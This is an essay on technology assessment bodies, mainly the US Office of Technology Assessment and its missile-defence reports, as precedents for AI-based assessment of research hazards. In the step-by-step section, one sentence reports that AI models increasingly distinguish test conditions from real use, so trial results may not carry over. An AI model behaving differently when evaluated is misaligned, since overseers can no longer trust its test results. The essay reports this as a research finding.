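# Technology assessment offices as precedents for AI-based foresight of research hazards

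## What technology assessment is and what an AI-based assessor would do

Technology assessment is the organised study of a technology's likely good and bad effects, done to inform public decisions. Since 1972 several legislatures have funded permanent assessment offices to do this work. The best known, the Office of Technology Assessment, served the US Congress until Congress withdrew its funding in 1995. Germany, Denmark and Flanders set up others. Research funders have also paid for foresight within scientific programmes, notably in human genetics and nanotechnology.

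AI systems can now do much of the reading, forecasting and drafting that such studies require. An AI-based assessor is a body, existing or proposed, in which AI systems do most of this work. One of its tasks would be to judge research hazards before anyone runs the research. A research hazard is a serious harm that could follow from carrying out a line of research or from knowing its results. No AI-based assessor has a long record at this. Much of the assessment offices' long record concerns matters that better software would not change, such as who may ask for a study, who reads it, and how long the sponsor (whoever pays for an office and can cut or end its funding) keeps paying.

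### Definition and neighbouring activities

*The Technology Assessment Act of 1972* gave the U.S. Congress a new office whose main job was to tell it early on what good and harm new uses of technology were likely to do. Under the Act, the office was to identify impacts, trace cause and effect where possible, find alternative methods and programmes, compare their impacts, present the findings, and point out where more research was necessary. Congress intended to treat the results as "one factor" in its decisions.

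Forecasting is part of technology assessment, but people disagreed from the start about how large a part. Emilio Daddario, the congressman who led the campaign for the Office of Technology Assessment, wrote in 1967 that assessment "is not technological forecasting or program planning". He saw prediction only as a way to show legislators what might follow from each of their options. In 1970 the White House's National Goals Research Staff described technology assessment as "nothing more than a systematic planning or forecasting process" that sets out options and costs. Both statements appear in the history of the term in the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020).

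Risk analysis is narrower than technology assessment because it only estimates how likely and how severe a specified harm is. An assessment may include a risk analysis, but it also covers benefits, affected groups and alternatives. Unlike a regulator, an assessment office cannot forbid or require anything and can only inform those who can.

Daddario's early definition of technology assessment was modest in scope. Assessors were to concentrate on short-term effects that natural science can measure and that they could predict "with a useful degree of probability", and to take present values and motives as fixed. Deliberate misuse of a scientific result depends on somebody's motives, so this scope excluded a good part of the problem of research hazards. In 1971 the Legislative Reference Service, then the research arm of Congress, asked for far more. It wanted assessors to foresee the catastrophic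 consequences of each proposed technology, and society to avoid them, before the technology became entrenched.

The other feature is what the assessments study. Daddario's 1967 bill had covered the side-effects of "applied research and technology", whereas the 1972 Act refers to applications. Early assessments tended even more towards things already in use. A speaker told the American Bar Association in 1975 that, in a survey for the National Science Foundation, about nine in ten assessments had begun from an existing problem and one in ten from a new technology.

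An academic witness told Daddario's subcommittee in 1970 that technology assessment was "conceptually impossible". The witness argued that societies are too complex for anyone to work out a technology's effects, even in retrospect, and that markets should guide technology instead. The first claim can be tested by checking the accuracy of the offices' reports. But markets are poorly suited to handling research hazards, because the people a dangerous result would harm are seldom buyers or sellers.

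### The Collingridge dilemma

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, made a more careful version of the sceptic's point, which Genus and Stirling quote in full in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018). While a technology is new and society could still control it, too little is known about its harmful consequences to justify control. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow", because other technologies, firms and habits have grown up around the technology.

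Collingridge recommended choosing technologies that are easy to correct, rather than trying to forecast better, so that a government can recover when it is wrong about the future. This means keeping several options open, preferring small units to large ones, and favouring decisions with a low "control cost", the cost of applying a remedy once a decision turns out to be mistaken.

That solution is mostly unavailable when the harm comes from knowing a result. A government can shut down a power station, though doing so is expensive, but it cannot make readers forget a published method. Even when a result is unpublished, people who hear of it learn that it can be achieved. Control is therefore nearly impossible after disclosure, and any protection must come early, when the least is known about the consequences. This is why a tool that might improve foresight at that stage is appealing.

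The dilemma is only a tendency, however, and some risks have been managed better than its strongest form suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on some forty years of mainly environmental and safety regulation, sorts these better-managed risks into three groups. In the first, the technology is new but the mechanism of harm is familiar, as with a new factory that emits a known pollutant. In the second, engineers and operators have built precaution into the equipment and the routine, as in civil aviation. The third consists of risks from scientific research itself, as distinct from technology that people later deploy. This third group is encouraging for laboratory accidents, because the work happens at a few sites under identifiable managers, but much less so for dangerous knowledge, which causes harm elsewhere after the research is over. The article counts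 newly identified mechanisms of harm, and risks that depend on how people respond to an innovation, among the hard cases. It also finds that formal technology assessments have rarely informed collective decisions about risk in advance, and have tended to turn to easier questions or become procedural exercises.

AI policy faces a version of this problem, which the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, while governments that wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. According to the report, several AI companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 without waiting for such data, because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. An assessor of research hazards would often have to report a similar finding,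 that a danger is unproven but cannot be ruled out.

### The assessor's work, step by step

Suppose a laboratory applies for a grant to learn what allows an animal virus to spread between mammals. An AI-based assessor would deal with the application in five steps.

An AI-based assessor would first read incoming proposals, new papers and preprints, and pick out the few that deserve closer study. Assessment offices have mainly found topics by asking people. The Danish Board of Technology, in its account of the *TAMI* project, describes an open call that brought in 100 to 200 ideas, which staff rated on six criteria before looking further into about 20. In one round, the German parliament proposed close to 70 topics and its office had capacity for 12, according to EPTA's *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions* (2017), a survey by the network of European parliamentary offices. Machine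 reading would ease that shortage of capacity. It would also shift study from broad topics that politicians already know about to single projects that almost nobody has heard of.

The next step is to forecast what the experiment will probably find, how probable that finding is, and how soon others would make it anyway. Assessment offices regularly described where a technology was heading, but they rarely attached numerical probabilities or judged a piece of research before it started.

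Then comes the estimate of harm. In its simplest form, for harm through misuse, the calculation is

expected extra harm = (p₁ − p₀) × q × L

where p₁ is the chance that the result becomes known within, say, ten years if the project goes ahead, p₀ is the same chance if it does not, q is the chance that somebody turns the known result into a disaster, and L is the size of the disaster. Accidents during the work need a separate term. Take invented values of 0.6 for p₁, 0.4 for p₀, one in a thousand for q and a million deaths for L. The answer is 200 expected deaths, which the assessor would set against the lives that the research might save. But if q could as easily be one in a hundred or one in a hundred thousand, the answer runs from 2,000 down to 2.

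Some of the terms are easier to learn to estimate than others. Experiments finish every week, so someone who forecasts their results can build up a track record. Disasters from the misuse of research are too rare for that, and reading faster does not obviously help. Even for experimental results, an AI system's good scores in a trial may not carry over to real use, since Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish between the two.

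In the fourth step, the assessor sets out policy options and the pros and cons of each, without recommending one. For the virus project, the options might include funding it as it stands, funding a safer design that answers the same question, limiting what the laboratory publishes, or refusing the grant. The old offices had the most practice at this step, and the 1972 Act called for it in its clauses on alternative methods and programmes.

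Last, the assessor reports to someone who can act. The offices reported to parliaments, which act through laws and budgets. For a single grant, a programme manager at a funding agency, a biosafety committee or a journal editor is more likely to have the power to act, and the assessment may be useful only in the few weeks before a decision. Publication is also more difficult. Congress allowed its office to publish reports unless security law or certain other grounds prevented it, and outsiders relied heavily on the published reports to check the work. But a careful public account of why a research result would be dangerous can itself direct people towards that result.

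### How to tell whether foresight was useful

Decision-makers can ignore a warning even when it is correct. *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) examines why some scientific advice affects decisions and some does not, and a journal article, *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), brought the argument to a wider readership. Advice needs to be salient, credible and legitimate. It is salient if it answers a question the decision-maker faces, in time to matter. It is credible if users regard it as technically sound, and legitimate if they see the process behind it as fair and respectful of their interests. Each audience judges these properties for itself, so a report may be credible to a ministry and worthless to a farmer.

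Advice that falls below a threshold on any one of these properties tends to fail, however well it does on the others. The Global Biodiversity Assessment was sound science, but the parties to the biodiversity convention had little interest in the questions it addressed and largely ignored it. Efforts to raise one property often lower another. Involving officials in framing the questions makes a study more relevant but can make it look political, while keeping the scientists apart protects their standing but leaves them guessing at what officials need. The properties sometimes rise together. In south-west Nebraska, farmers and state managers chose the questions for a groundwater model, scientists built it, and two local officials acted as go-betweens, with good results on every property. Cash and colleagues admit that they have no formula for the balance. Their cases come from water, climate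 forecasting, farming and fisheries, where users see the outcome season after season, and the pattern may be weaker where outcomes are rare or secret.

Cash and colleagues observe that people who cannot check a technical claim judge it by who took part, how the work was done, and whether the source has been right before. An AI-based assessor would have few eminent participants and, at first, no track record.

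A second yardstick comes from TAMI, a project funded by the European Commission on which a dozen institutions, most of them engaged in technology assessment, worked together in 2002 and 2003. Decker and Ladikas (2004), in *EU-Projekt*, report that the project defined impact as any change in what relevant actors know, think or do in the public debate on a technological issue. It classified impacts by both these three kinds of change and three aspects of an issue.

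| Aspect of the issue | Change in knowledge | Change in attitudes | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | Overview of technical options and consequences | New topics on the political agenda; public debate | New inquiry or action plan; new policy direction |
| Society | Map of the conflicts between groups | Self-reflection among opponents; an end to deadlock | New forms of governance; wider public debate |
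| Policy | Review of policy aims and existing policies | Broader policies; a sense of democratic legitimacy | Choice among alternatives; new law |

The definition is broad, since it counts a report as having an impact even if it only teaches somebody something, and that breadth served the interests of those who proposed it. It is also reasonable, because several offices told EPTA that bills seldom cite the studies behind them, so a count of new laws would miss much of what an office does. For research hazards, the last column should still count most. Knowledge and attitudes may lead to action, but the danger falls only when somebody changes, delays or drops a project.

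Neither yardstick measures accuracy. Advice can be salient, credible and legitimate but still wrong, and it can lead a parliament to act on an error. Each office or programme therefore has to be examined on five questions: who asked for the work; who paid, and what happened to the money afterwards; how the assessors produced their foresight, including which experts and evidence they used and how much contact they had with the people who would use it; whether it was right; and what anyone did with it. The request rule, which sets who may ask an office for a study, largely determines whether a hazard comes up at all. Accuracy is often the hardest to establish, because a warning that stops a project also removes the chance to see whether the harm would have come. One must then rely on claims that time did test, about costs, dates and technical feasibility.

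## How the US Office of Technology Assessment produced its reports, 1972–1995

### Why Congress wanted its own experts

In the 1960s Congress voted growing sums for space, defence and research programmes that few of its members could evaluate. Most of the specialists who could evaluate them worked for the president. In a 1963 speech quoted by the Congressional Research Service, Senator Edward Bartlett complained that committees often relied on the scientists who had conceived a programme and would spend the money if Congress approved it. In *Technology Assessment* (1994), Peter Blair, then an assistant director of the Office of Technology Assessment, recalled that later disputes over a supersonic airliner, an antiballistic missile system and the Trans-Alaska pipeline made this imbalance in expertise more obvious.

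Emilio Daddario had wanted something broader, an early warning of technology's side-effects, especially on the environment. Kunkle (1995) argues in *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?* that this idea alone would probably not have got the bill passed. Critics of regulation mocked the proposal as "technology harassment", and Daddario and his allies came to rely more on the argument that Congress needed its own advice. Kunkle's best evidence is an amendment from Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat. The original bill would have let the president name four members of the new office's governing board, and Brooks thought this would in effect give the president control of seven votes out of eleven. The House rewrote the clause so that only members of Congress would sit on the board, then passed the bill by 256 votes to 118, with Republicans split almost evenly.

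Under the final Act, the board had six senators and six representatives, with three from each party in each chamber. Its chair alternated between the House and the Senate. The board appointed a director for six years and could remove the director sooner. An advisory council of ten outsiders and the heads of two other congressional agencies reviewed the Office's work, but only when the board asked. A committee chair, the board, or the director in consultation with the board could request an assessment. A committee chair could also make a request on behalf of the committee's senior minority member or a majority of the committee.

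Only people on a short list could start an OTA assessment. A scientist worried about a colleague's experiment, or an ordinary member of Congress, first had to interest one of them.

The board soon gave priority to its own members' questions. Its first chairman, Senator Edward Kennedy, proposed a study of generic drugs to help a health subcommittee that he also led. The board went ahead without the advisory council, which was not due to meet for another month. Harold Brown, the physicist who chaired the council, resigned in 1975. *Science and Congress*, a history of the Office in the magazine *The New Atlantis*, reports his complaint that the staff worked on immediate problems at the expense of the indirect effects of new technologies. Kunkle judged that the Office had already become an on-demand advice service instead of the early-warning body that Daddario had imagined.

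### The crisis of 1977

Several board members placed their own aides on the Office's staff in these years. Kennedy became chairman for a second time in 1977, and Daddario resigned that May. Newspapers reported a claim that Kennedy had forced him out to make room for a long-time aide. A week later a Republican board member quit, calling the Office a "one-man operation". *Reassessing the Office of Technology Assessment* (Warner, 1984), a critical paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, names her as Representative Marjorie Holt. The *New York Times* columnist William Safire predicted a flow of reports proving Kennedy right about everything. Appropriators cut the Office's budget, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026).

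Nobody has proved that Kennedy forced the resignation, and Kennedy denied trying to take over. In his resignation letter, quoted in the Office of Technology Assessment's *Annual Report to the Congress for 1977*, Daddario wrote that he had planned from the start to leave. Decades later, he still said he recalled no interference. Both men had reasons to play the matter down, but the charge was easy to believe because the aides were in fact on the payroll.

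Russell Peterson, a chemist and former Republican governor of Delaware, succeeded Daddario. By Peterson's account, the heads of the national academies had warned him not to take the job without the power to hire and fire. Peterson ended the placements. When a senator threatened to halve the budget in response, Peterson said he would rather have half the budget and a credible organisation.

Peterson then tried to choose the subjects as well. With advice from more than 5,000 outsiders, his staff drew up a list of long-range priorities, including a study of population growth that discussed contraception. Senator Orrin Hatch, a board member, was furious, and Peterson left in early 1979 after little more than a year. Kunkle writes that this attempt to gain autonomy nearly destroyed the Office.

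His successor, the physicist John Gibbons, stayed until 1993 and kept the Office out of partisan fights. Gibbons surveyed the committees every year about what they needed. The board stopped choosing project staff and advisory panellists, which Blair considered crucial to the Office's reputation for objectivity. Under this arrangement, the Office gained control over who did the work but largely gave up choosing the topics.

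### From request to publication

By the 1980s, an assessment typically began with staff suggesting ideas to committee aides, before any formal request. A Senate aide told Warner that the Office was continually "lobbying" legislators for requests. The formal request was a letter from the committee chair, usually with the support of the senior member from the other party and often that of other committees. An internal group then considered who in Congress would use the study, who had a stake in the outcome and whether the Office had the people to do it. After consulting other interested committees, the director took a proposal to the board.

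The board's criteria included whether a technology would have marked, imminent and possibly irreversible effects, a criterion that would have suited research hazards well. In practice, members rarely questioned a proposal at length. Warner reports that their meetings averaged less than an hour because aides had settled most disagreements beforehand.

A small team produced each report, typically a full-time project director, a senior analyst and a research assistant. Contractors analysed data or wrote case studies, and about 40% of the research staff were temporary recruits for particular projects, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *The Assessment Process*. Much of the job was to collect and judge what others already knew. For a 1983 report on the polygraph, the staff assessed existing studies instead of running their own experiments, and found no scientific case for using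 the machine to screen employees. Five years later, Congress restricted its use by employers.

The best evidence on the Office of Technology Assessment's methods is its own study, *Policy Analysis at OTA* (1993). A team of five employees examined 18 full reports, two from each of the nine programmes, and asked congressional staff and outside experts for their opinions. Half of the reports used workshops to analyse the problem, and half used literature reviews. About 40% used case studies, and only about a fifth used quantitative analysis. Formal forecasting does not appear among the usual methods, and any foresight in the reports came mostly from reading and from discussion among informed people.

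Each major study had an advisory panel of 12 to 20 people from science, industry, labour and consumer groups, which met two or three times to criticise the plan and the drafts. The Office looked for members who disagreed and did not ask them to reach consensus. Its staff kept responsibility for the conclusions. Blair explained that Congress would probably not have asked for the study if consensus had been possible. The National Academies, the other main source of scientific advice to Congress, usually required their committees to agree on recommendations. A former director of the Office told The New Atlantis that this requirement sometimes led the Academies to leave out people with conflicting views.

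As many as 75 to 100 outsiders then reviewed the draft. The project team decided which criticisms to accept, but the director and the board received a memorandum listing the main criticisms and the team's responses. Board approval meant that the Office had followed its process properly, so members could approve a report they disliked. Blair describes a board member who voted to release a report on the textile industry and the next day issued a press release attacking some of its options. After approval, the report went to the committees that had requested it and a summary went to every member of Congress. The full report was also available to the public.

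These safeguards applied fully only to the slowest type of publication. The director could spend up to $30,000 on a study without board approval, and could publish a background paper without the board's consent. The 1984 paper on missile defence that angered the Pentagon was produced this way.

The reports ended with policy options, usually without a recommendation. The 1993 team found no ban on recommendations in the Act and no written policy on them from the board or a director, though many employees believed the law prohibited them. Seven of the 18 reports contained statements that could be read as recommendations, and the team judged those in three reports well supported.

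Options were also the weakest part of the work. About eight of the 18 reports offered little or no analysis of each option's cost, effectiveness or side effects. Options usually came from staff brainstorming and from the project director "sitting and thinking", in the team's words. Programme managers had chosen the 18 reports, so the sample is unlikely to make the Office look worse than it was.

Thirteen of the reports started from a problem that somebody wanted to fix, and five started from a technology and its possible effects. The team rated the policy analysis lower in those five. It recognised that five reports are too few to settle anything, but the suggested explanation, that present problems are easier to grasp than future ones, is plausible. This matters for research hazards because an assessor of proposed research would always be working on future problems.

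### Money and staff

Congress was the Office's only sponsor and funded it through an annual appropriations law. The staff caps in the table and the budgets for the first and last years come from the Congressional Research Service, and the budgets for the years between come from Warner.

| Fiscal year | Budget | Legal limit on staff employees |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | $2.0 million | none |
| 1982 | $12.1 million | 130 |
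| 1984 | $14.8 million | 139 |
| 1985 | $15.6 million | 143 |
| 1995 | $21.3 million | 143 |

Inflation accounts for much of the rise in the office's budget. In 2019 dollars, the budget rose from $8.6 million in fiscal 1974 to a peak of $35.1 million in fiscal 1992, then fell to $33.4 million in fiscal 1995. Congress first capped the office's staff for fiscal 1978, at 130 employees. The cap was 143 from fiscal 1985 to fiscal 1995, although temporary staff brought the number of people working there to about 200.

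Congress received about 750 products from the Office over its lifetime, including background papers, memoranda, case studies and workshop proceedings as well as full assessments. A full assessment had direct costs of around $500,000. The Office could work on so many subjects because outsiders gave it their time. The Office counted nearly 5,000 panellists and workshop participants each year, while The New Atlantis puts the number of outside experts at perhaps 2,000.

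### Neutrality as a way to survive

The best-known explanation of the Office's caution comes from the political scientist Bruce Bimber. In *The Politics of Expertise in Congress*, he argues that an institution's structure shapes how its experts behave. An adviser who serves one person, such as a president, can do well by being loyal. Congress has two chambers, two parties and many committees, and any of their leaders may one day control the budget. An agency that takes sides wins some friends but gives everyone else a reason to cut its money. Neutrality is therefore a strategy for survival, whatever the experts' professional ideals, because all these leaders can use the agency's work and none of them has to fight it.

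The events of the late 1970s fit this account. The Office nearly failed when one senator seemed to control it, and again when its director pursued his own agenda. It recovered under a director who avoided both problems. In 1991, a joint project of two Washington research institutes, the American Enterprise Institute and the Brookings Institution, described the Office as "highly credible" to members of both parties. Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise* (2019) quotes this description and the project's explanation that the Office had avoided firm stands on policy. But Bimber drew the theory largely from this one agency, with shorter comparisons to three other congressional agencies, so the fit supports it less than it seems to.

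Neutrality also had drawbacks. One leading congressman complained to the *New York Times* that Congress needed "clear strategic advice", not lists of options. Both parties trusted the Office, but the Federation of American Scientists argues that too few members ever relied on it, which left it vulnerable when Congress looked for savings in 1995. When assessing research hazards, the right advice is sometimes that a particular experiment should not go ahead. An agency that survives by offending nobody has good reason to soften that advice or obscure it in a list of options.

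### Was it too slow?

Slowness was probably the most frequent criticism of the Office, from friends as well as opponents. The 1993 team put the average time to produce a full report at 24 months. Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, said that reports too often arrived well after Congress had decided.

Defenders answered that committees did not have to wait for the finished report, because staff testified, briefed members, wrote memoranda and commented on bills while a study was under way. Julie Gorte, a former employee, told The New Atlantis that the Office mostly handled "termites in the basement", meaning slow-building problems rather than immediate threats. Such subjects return to Congress repeatedly, and the 1993 team knew of several laws that passed about five years after a report and clearly reflected it.

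The first answer is only partly convincing, because interim work delayed the main report. Staff on one project spent as much time analysing bills as they did on the full assessment. The second answer works for laws, which Congress can amend, but not for a grant decision, where an assessor may have only a few weeks.

Some of the delay was avoidable. *Exploring the Moon and Mars*, one of the 18 reports, took about six person-months, and the 1993 team counted it among the Office's high-quality work. A study of car fuel economy took about 15 person-months. Both had experienced project directors who already knew something about the subject. AI systems might give every project a similar head start, but much of the usual schedule went to panel meetings, reading and replies by dozens of reviewers, and the board's approval of the proposal and later the report. The team expected that faster assessments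 might need smaller panels and paid reviewers, but a smaller panel leaves out some of the disagreement that made the reports credible.

### Hidden value judgements

In *Reinventing Technology Assessment* (2010), Richard Sclove, an advocate of citizen participation in science policy, credits the Office with rigorous analysis and a review process that kept its studies non-partisan. But he argues that it sometimes helped to give the misleading impression that policy analysis can be objective. Decisions about which effects to study, which options to list and whose losses to count depend on values. Sclove adds that the Office never developed a way to bring in the informed views of lay people.

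Former employees rejected the last point. One, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, called the charge "outrageous" and said that the process was "nothing if not participatory". Another, Fred Wood, agreed that participation had been a basic principle but conceded that it took time and did not always achieve balance. The employees were thinking of the industries, unions and campaign groups on the panels, while Sclove meant citizens who represented no organisation. Sclove is right on that narrower point, since a panel of organised interests can still miss people who do not yet know that a technology will affect them, such as the future victims of a research accident.

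The 1993 review gives Sclove considerable support on the question of objectivity. The team found lapses of objectivity, most of them minor, in seven of the 18 reports. One report was so one-sided that readers could have taken it for advocacy. Another discussed how to carry out a policy without saying why the policy was worth having. The team heard no complaint that the Office favoured a party, but one outside expert said that its options leaned towards federal action, and only a few of the 18 reports included options for less federal action. The team thought this unsurprising in work for a national legislature, but warned that readers might still see an ideological bias. Conservatives did, complaining that the Office lent scientific authority to liberal preferences. Their complaint came from a different political direction from Sclove's but concerned the same hidden choices.

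Neither Sclove nor the reviewers concluded that the Office should have taken sides. The team asked analysts to recognise the value judgements in their work and state them openly. A contributor to *Ethics in Technology Assessment*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues similarly that an assessor can make values explicit and remain non-partisan. For a research hazard, that would mean stating how many expected deaths a likely medical benefit could justify, and for whom. Bimber's account suggests that an office with twelve politicians on its board would hesitate to do this, because a stated value judgement gives opponents something specific to attack.

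## The Office's reports on missile defence, genetic engineering and weapons of mass destruction

Some of the Office's forecasts are now old enough to check. The most useful ones for research hazards concern missile defence, where Congress had to decide how much to spend on research into weapons that had not yet been built, and genetic engineering, where scientists feared that an experiment might create a dangerous microbe. Two 1993 reports on weapons of mass destruction are also relevant because the Office published them openly, even though information on that subject can be dangerous.

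### Ashton Carter's paper of 1984

In March 1983 President Reagan called for a research programme to end the threat from nuclear missiles. The Pentagon turned the idea into the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which the press called "Star Wars". According to Warner, the Office expected Congress to ask about it and commissioned a study in advance from Ashton Carter, a physicist and former employee who had moved to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and much later became Secretary of Defense. The study cost $29,700, just within the director's own spending limit. When Carter was about half finished, two senators, one from each party, asked for the results. The request rule therefore had little effect here, because the staff had already chosen the subject.

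Carter (1984), in *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space*, examined whether lasers, particle beams and similar weapons could destroy Soviet missiles in the boost phase, the few minutes in which their engines burn. His main conclusion was that a perfect or near-perfect defence, meaning one that would limit a Soviet attack on American society to about 100 megatons or less, was too remote a prospect for the government to base its policy on or for the public to count on. The Office avoided making recommendations, but this conclusion was unusually close to one.

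Much of the argument was about cost, which Carter illustrated with a simple example in which interceptors never miss. If ten warheads threaten ten missile silos and the defender wants to save only one silo, the defender can wait for the attack, pick a silo and protect it with a single interceptor. If the targets are ten cities and the defender wants to save them all, every city needs ten interceptors of its own, or 100 in total, because the attacker can aim all ten warheads at any one city. If the attacker builds ten more warheads, the defender of the silos must buy one more interceptor, while the defender of the cities must buy 100 more.

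He added that experts had already found a countermeasure to every proposed defence. Most of these countermeasures needed only existing technology, unlike the defences. The Soviet Union could also redesign its forces to maximise damage to cities, or deliver weapons by other means, such as bombers and cruise missiles.

Caspar Weinberger, the Secretary of Defense, answered such pessimists by pointing out that eminent advisers had dismissed the atomic bomb and the intercontinental missile, and had quickly been proved wrong. Carter replied that the builders of the bomb had worked against natural constraints, which are predictable and do not change, whereas a missile defence must beat an opponent who studies it and adapts. The same distinction applies to research hazards, because an experiment's result depends on nature, while its misuse depends on people who can react to safeguards.

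Carter was much less certain about the components. He wrote that nobody knew whether or when engineers could build weapons with the required performance, and he treated the value of a partial defence as unresolved. He based his firm conclusion on features that any such defence would share, not on a prediction about lasers, which is probably why it has held up.

### The charge of bias

Senator Larry Pressler, one of the two who had asked for the paper, released it on 24 April 1984. The next day John Gibbons, the Office's director, read large parts of it to a Senate committee. In June the Deputy Secretary of Defense, William Taft, asked Gibbons to withdraw it, and the Pentagon complained of "numerous errors" and "false conclusions". Gibbons sent the paper and the Pentagon's criticisms to three outsiders: Charles Townes, a physicist who had shared a Nobel Prize for work that led to the laser;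 Glenn Kent, a retired Air Force general; and William Perry, a former Pentagon official. All three praised the paper and advised Gibbons to keep it in circulation, which he did.

Warner's paper for the Heritage Foundation attacked both the study and this review. It described all three reviewers as unsympathetic to missile defence and noted that Townes had publicly opposed the programme. It did not mention that Carter's acknowledgements list Kent among those who helped with the research, which made the review less independent than Gibbons suggested. But Warner cited three groups of experts who had criticised Carter's paper on technical grounds without describing any error they found.

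The complaint about secrecy had more substance. An Army official who read the draft warned that it contained sensitive material belonging to the Department of Energy and the SDI office, and according to Warner, the Office asked neither of them to clear it. Carter maintained that an adequate public account needed only well-known physics. A Pentagon inquiry found nobody in the department deliberately at fault, and the FBI declined to investigate without a request from the Office's board or one of the agencies involved. The Pentagon was reportedly reluctant to make that request, partly because it would have had to identify the sensitive passages publicly. An assessor of dangerous research would face the same problem in any dispute over what it had published.

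Warner also objected to the choice of Carter as author, because Carter had co-chaired a forum on space weapons for the Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposed the programme. The paper had no advisory panel and the board never reviewed it, yet newspapers and politicians treated it as the Office's official view. Warner proposed that the board approve every publication, that advisory panels be able to veto reports they found biased, and that the Office print the criticised agency's comments as an appendix. Printing the comments would have been fair and inexpensive. A veto would have let any panel with enough supporters of a programme suppress unfavourable reports on it.

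The Office followed its usual procedure for a second report in 1985, which The New Atlantis describes as more balanced and more equivocal than the first, though it still offered supporters of missile defence little hope. The quarrel was still going in April 1988, when Senator Jesse Helms told the Senate, two days after newspapers described a third report, that the Office's work on SDI was "both pernicious and distorted". He said the Office had been obsessed with discrediting the programme almost from the moment Reagan announced it.

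Rush Holt, a physicist and former Democratic congressman, gave the opposite account in 2016. He said it was clear to the Office that the technology would not work as claimed, "so they said so". The Congressional Research Service quotes both men, as well as Jon Peha, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. Peha thought it unsurprising that the minority party suspected bias, given that the other party had dominated Congress for as long as the Office existed.

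Helms and Holt were partly arguing about different things. Holt argued that the Office was right, and the evidence supports him on the central question. But an assessor can be right and still lose the trust of half its audience, and the Office made that more likely by hiring a known sceptic, skipping the panel and then choosing reviewers whom the programme's supporters had reason to distrust.

### The 1988 report on software

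The third report had a stronger mandate because Congress ordered it in an appropriations law for fiscal 1986, and the accompanying conference report required an analysis of the software. The advisory panel included executives from defence companies and David Parnas, a computer scientist who had publicly resigned from a Pentagon panel on SDI computing. The programme's chief scientist attended as an observer.

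By then the Pentagon planned to deploy defences in three phases, starting with rockets that would collide with Soviet missiles and warheads. The Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988) gives dates and conditions for each phase. On optimistic assumptions, the first might be ready between 1995 and 2000 and might destroy between a few warheads and "a modest fraction" of those in a Soviet attack. Stronger defences would soon have to follow, because the Soviet Union could improve its missiles. A government that started on the first phase before the later ones were shown to be feasible would be betting that they would prove so, accepting a defence that would become less effective, or hoping that the Soviet Union would agree to disarm.

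The best-known finding, about software, was that the missile defence system had a "significant probability" of suffering a catastrophic failure the first time it was used in a real war. The Office defined catastrophic failure as a loss of 90% or more of the system's performance, a threshold it admitted was arbitrary. Large software systems such as the telephone network had become dependable only after long use and repeated correction. A missile defence would have no such period of use, and engineers could not test it realistically in peacetime.

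SDI officials answered that the problems were manageable and that the armed forces had deployed other systems, including the Minuteman missile, without a complete test. The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* proposed decentralising control so that programmers could divide the software into smaller and simpler parts. That would reduce some of the complexity, but there would still be no wartime experience to draw on.

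Readers then disagreed about what the Office had predicted. The Los Angeles Times, in *The Nation: Panel Says 'Star Wars' Wouldn't Work*, reported that the system "likely" would fail. Gibbons and the general in charge of SDI wrote an unusual joint letter to the press explaining that a significant probability is not the same as likelihood. *The Strategic Defense Initiative* (1988), another Heritage paper, cited this letter as proof that the chance of failure was "remote". Yet the Office had explained the phrase in its report as a probability "large enough to take seriously". Within about three months, readers had taken the same two words to mean anything from probable to negligible. A range such as 10 to 40% (invented figures) would have prevented most of this confusion, but it would also have given critics a number to attack.

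The Pentagon also had considerable control over what the public could read. Congress received the classified version at the end of August 1987, and negotiations over a public version lasted until the following March. Even then, the Defense Department refused to release the last three chapters, which covered countermeasures and the defence's ability to survive an attack. The Office of Technology Assessment printed the chapters' tables of contents and a summary of their conclusions, and protested that withholding the rest stifled public debate without denying potential enemies anything. The CIA's internal memorandum *Requests from the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) for Briefing and Publications* records that the agency also refused the Office access for its work on missile defence, although the writer assumed that several of the same staff had been given access in 1980 for a study of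 a missile.

### How the missile defence forecasts turned out

Carter made several predictions besides the famous one, and later events allow a rough check on them.

| Carter's forecast in 1984 | How firmly he put it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A near-perfect defence of the population | Extremely remote | No country has built one |
| Beam weapons able to destroy missiles in the boost phase | Unknown whether or when | An airborne laser destroyed a missile in a US test in 2010, and the Pentagon later ended the project |
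| Beam weapons for other military uses | Clear that they will come | The US Navy put a laser on a ship in 2014, for use against drones and small boats |
| Change in the favoured technologies | Likely | By 1988 the first phase relied on colliding rockets instead of beams |
| New nuclear powers choosing intercontinental missiles to reach the United States | Unlikely | North Korea first tested such missiles in 2017 |

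The last forecast was the most clearly wrong, and it had consequences for policy because Carter inferred from it that missile defence had little importance for nuclear proliferation. The United States has since put interceptors in Alaska and California, mainly to stop a small attack from a country such as North Korea. Carter gave this forecast two sentences and did not support it with the kind of argument he made for his main conclusion.

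Even the successful forecast is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991 and the United States never tried to build the full system. Nobody learned whether it would have worked, and the prediction about software was never tested. The question is still open, because in 2025 President Trump ordered work on a new national defence that would include interceptors in space. Carter's arguments about cost and countermeasures would apply to it if it also aimed to protect every city from a major nuclear power.

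The reports' effect on decisions is also hard to establish. Shuger suggested in *How to Revolutionize Washington with 140 People* that the Office might already have "shot down" the missile defence programme, and The New Atlantis writes that the 1988 report gave Democrats arguments for scaling it back. In May 1988, Secretary of Defense Carlucci complained that the House had cut the administration's request by almost $1.5 billion. He called the cut irresponsible and threatened to recommend a veto (*Letter From Secretary of Defense Carlucci to Senator Nunn*, 1988).

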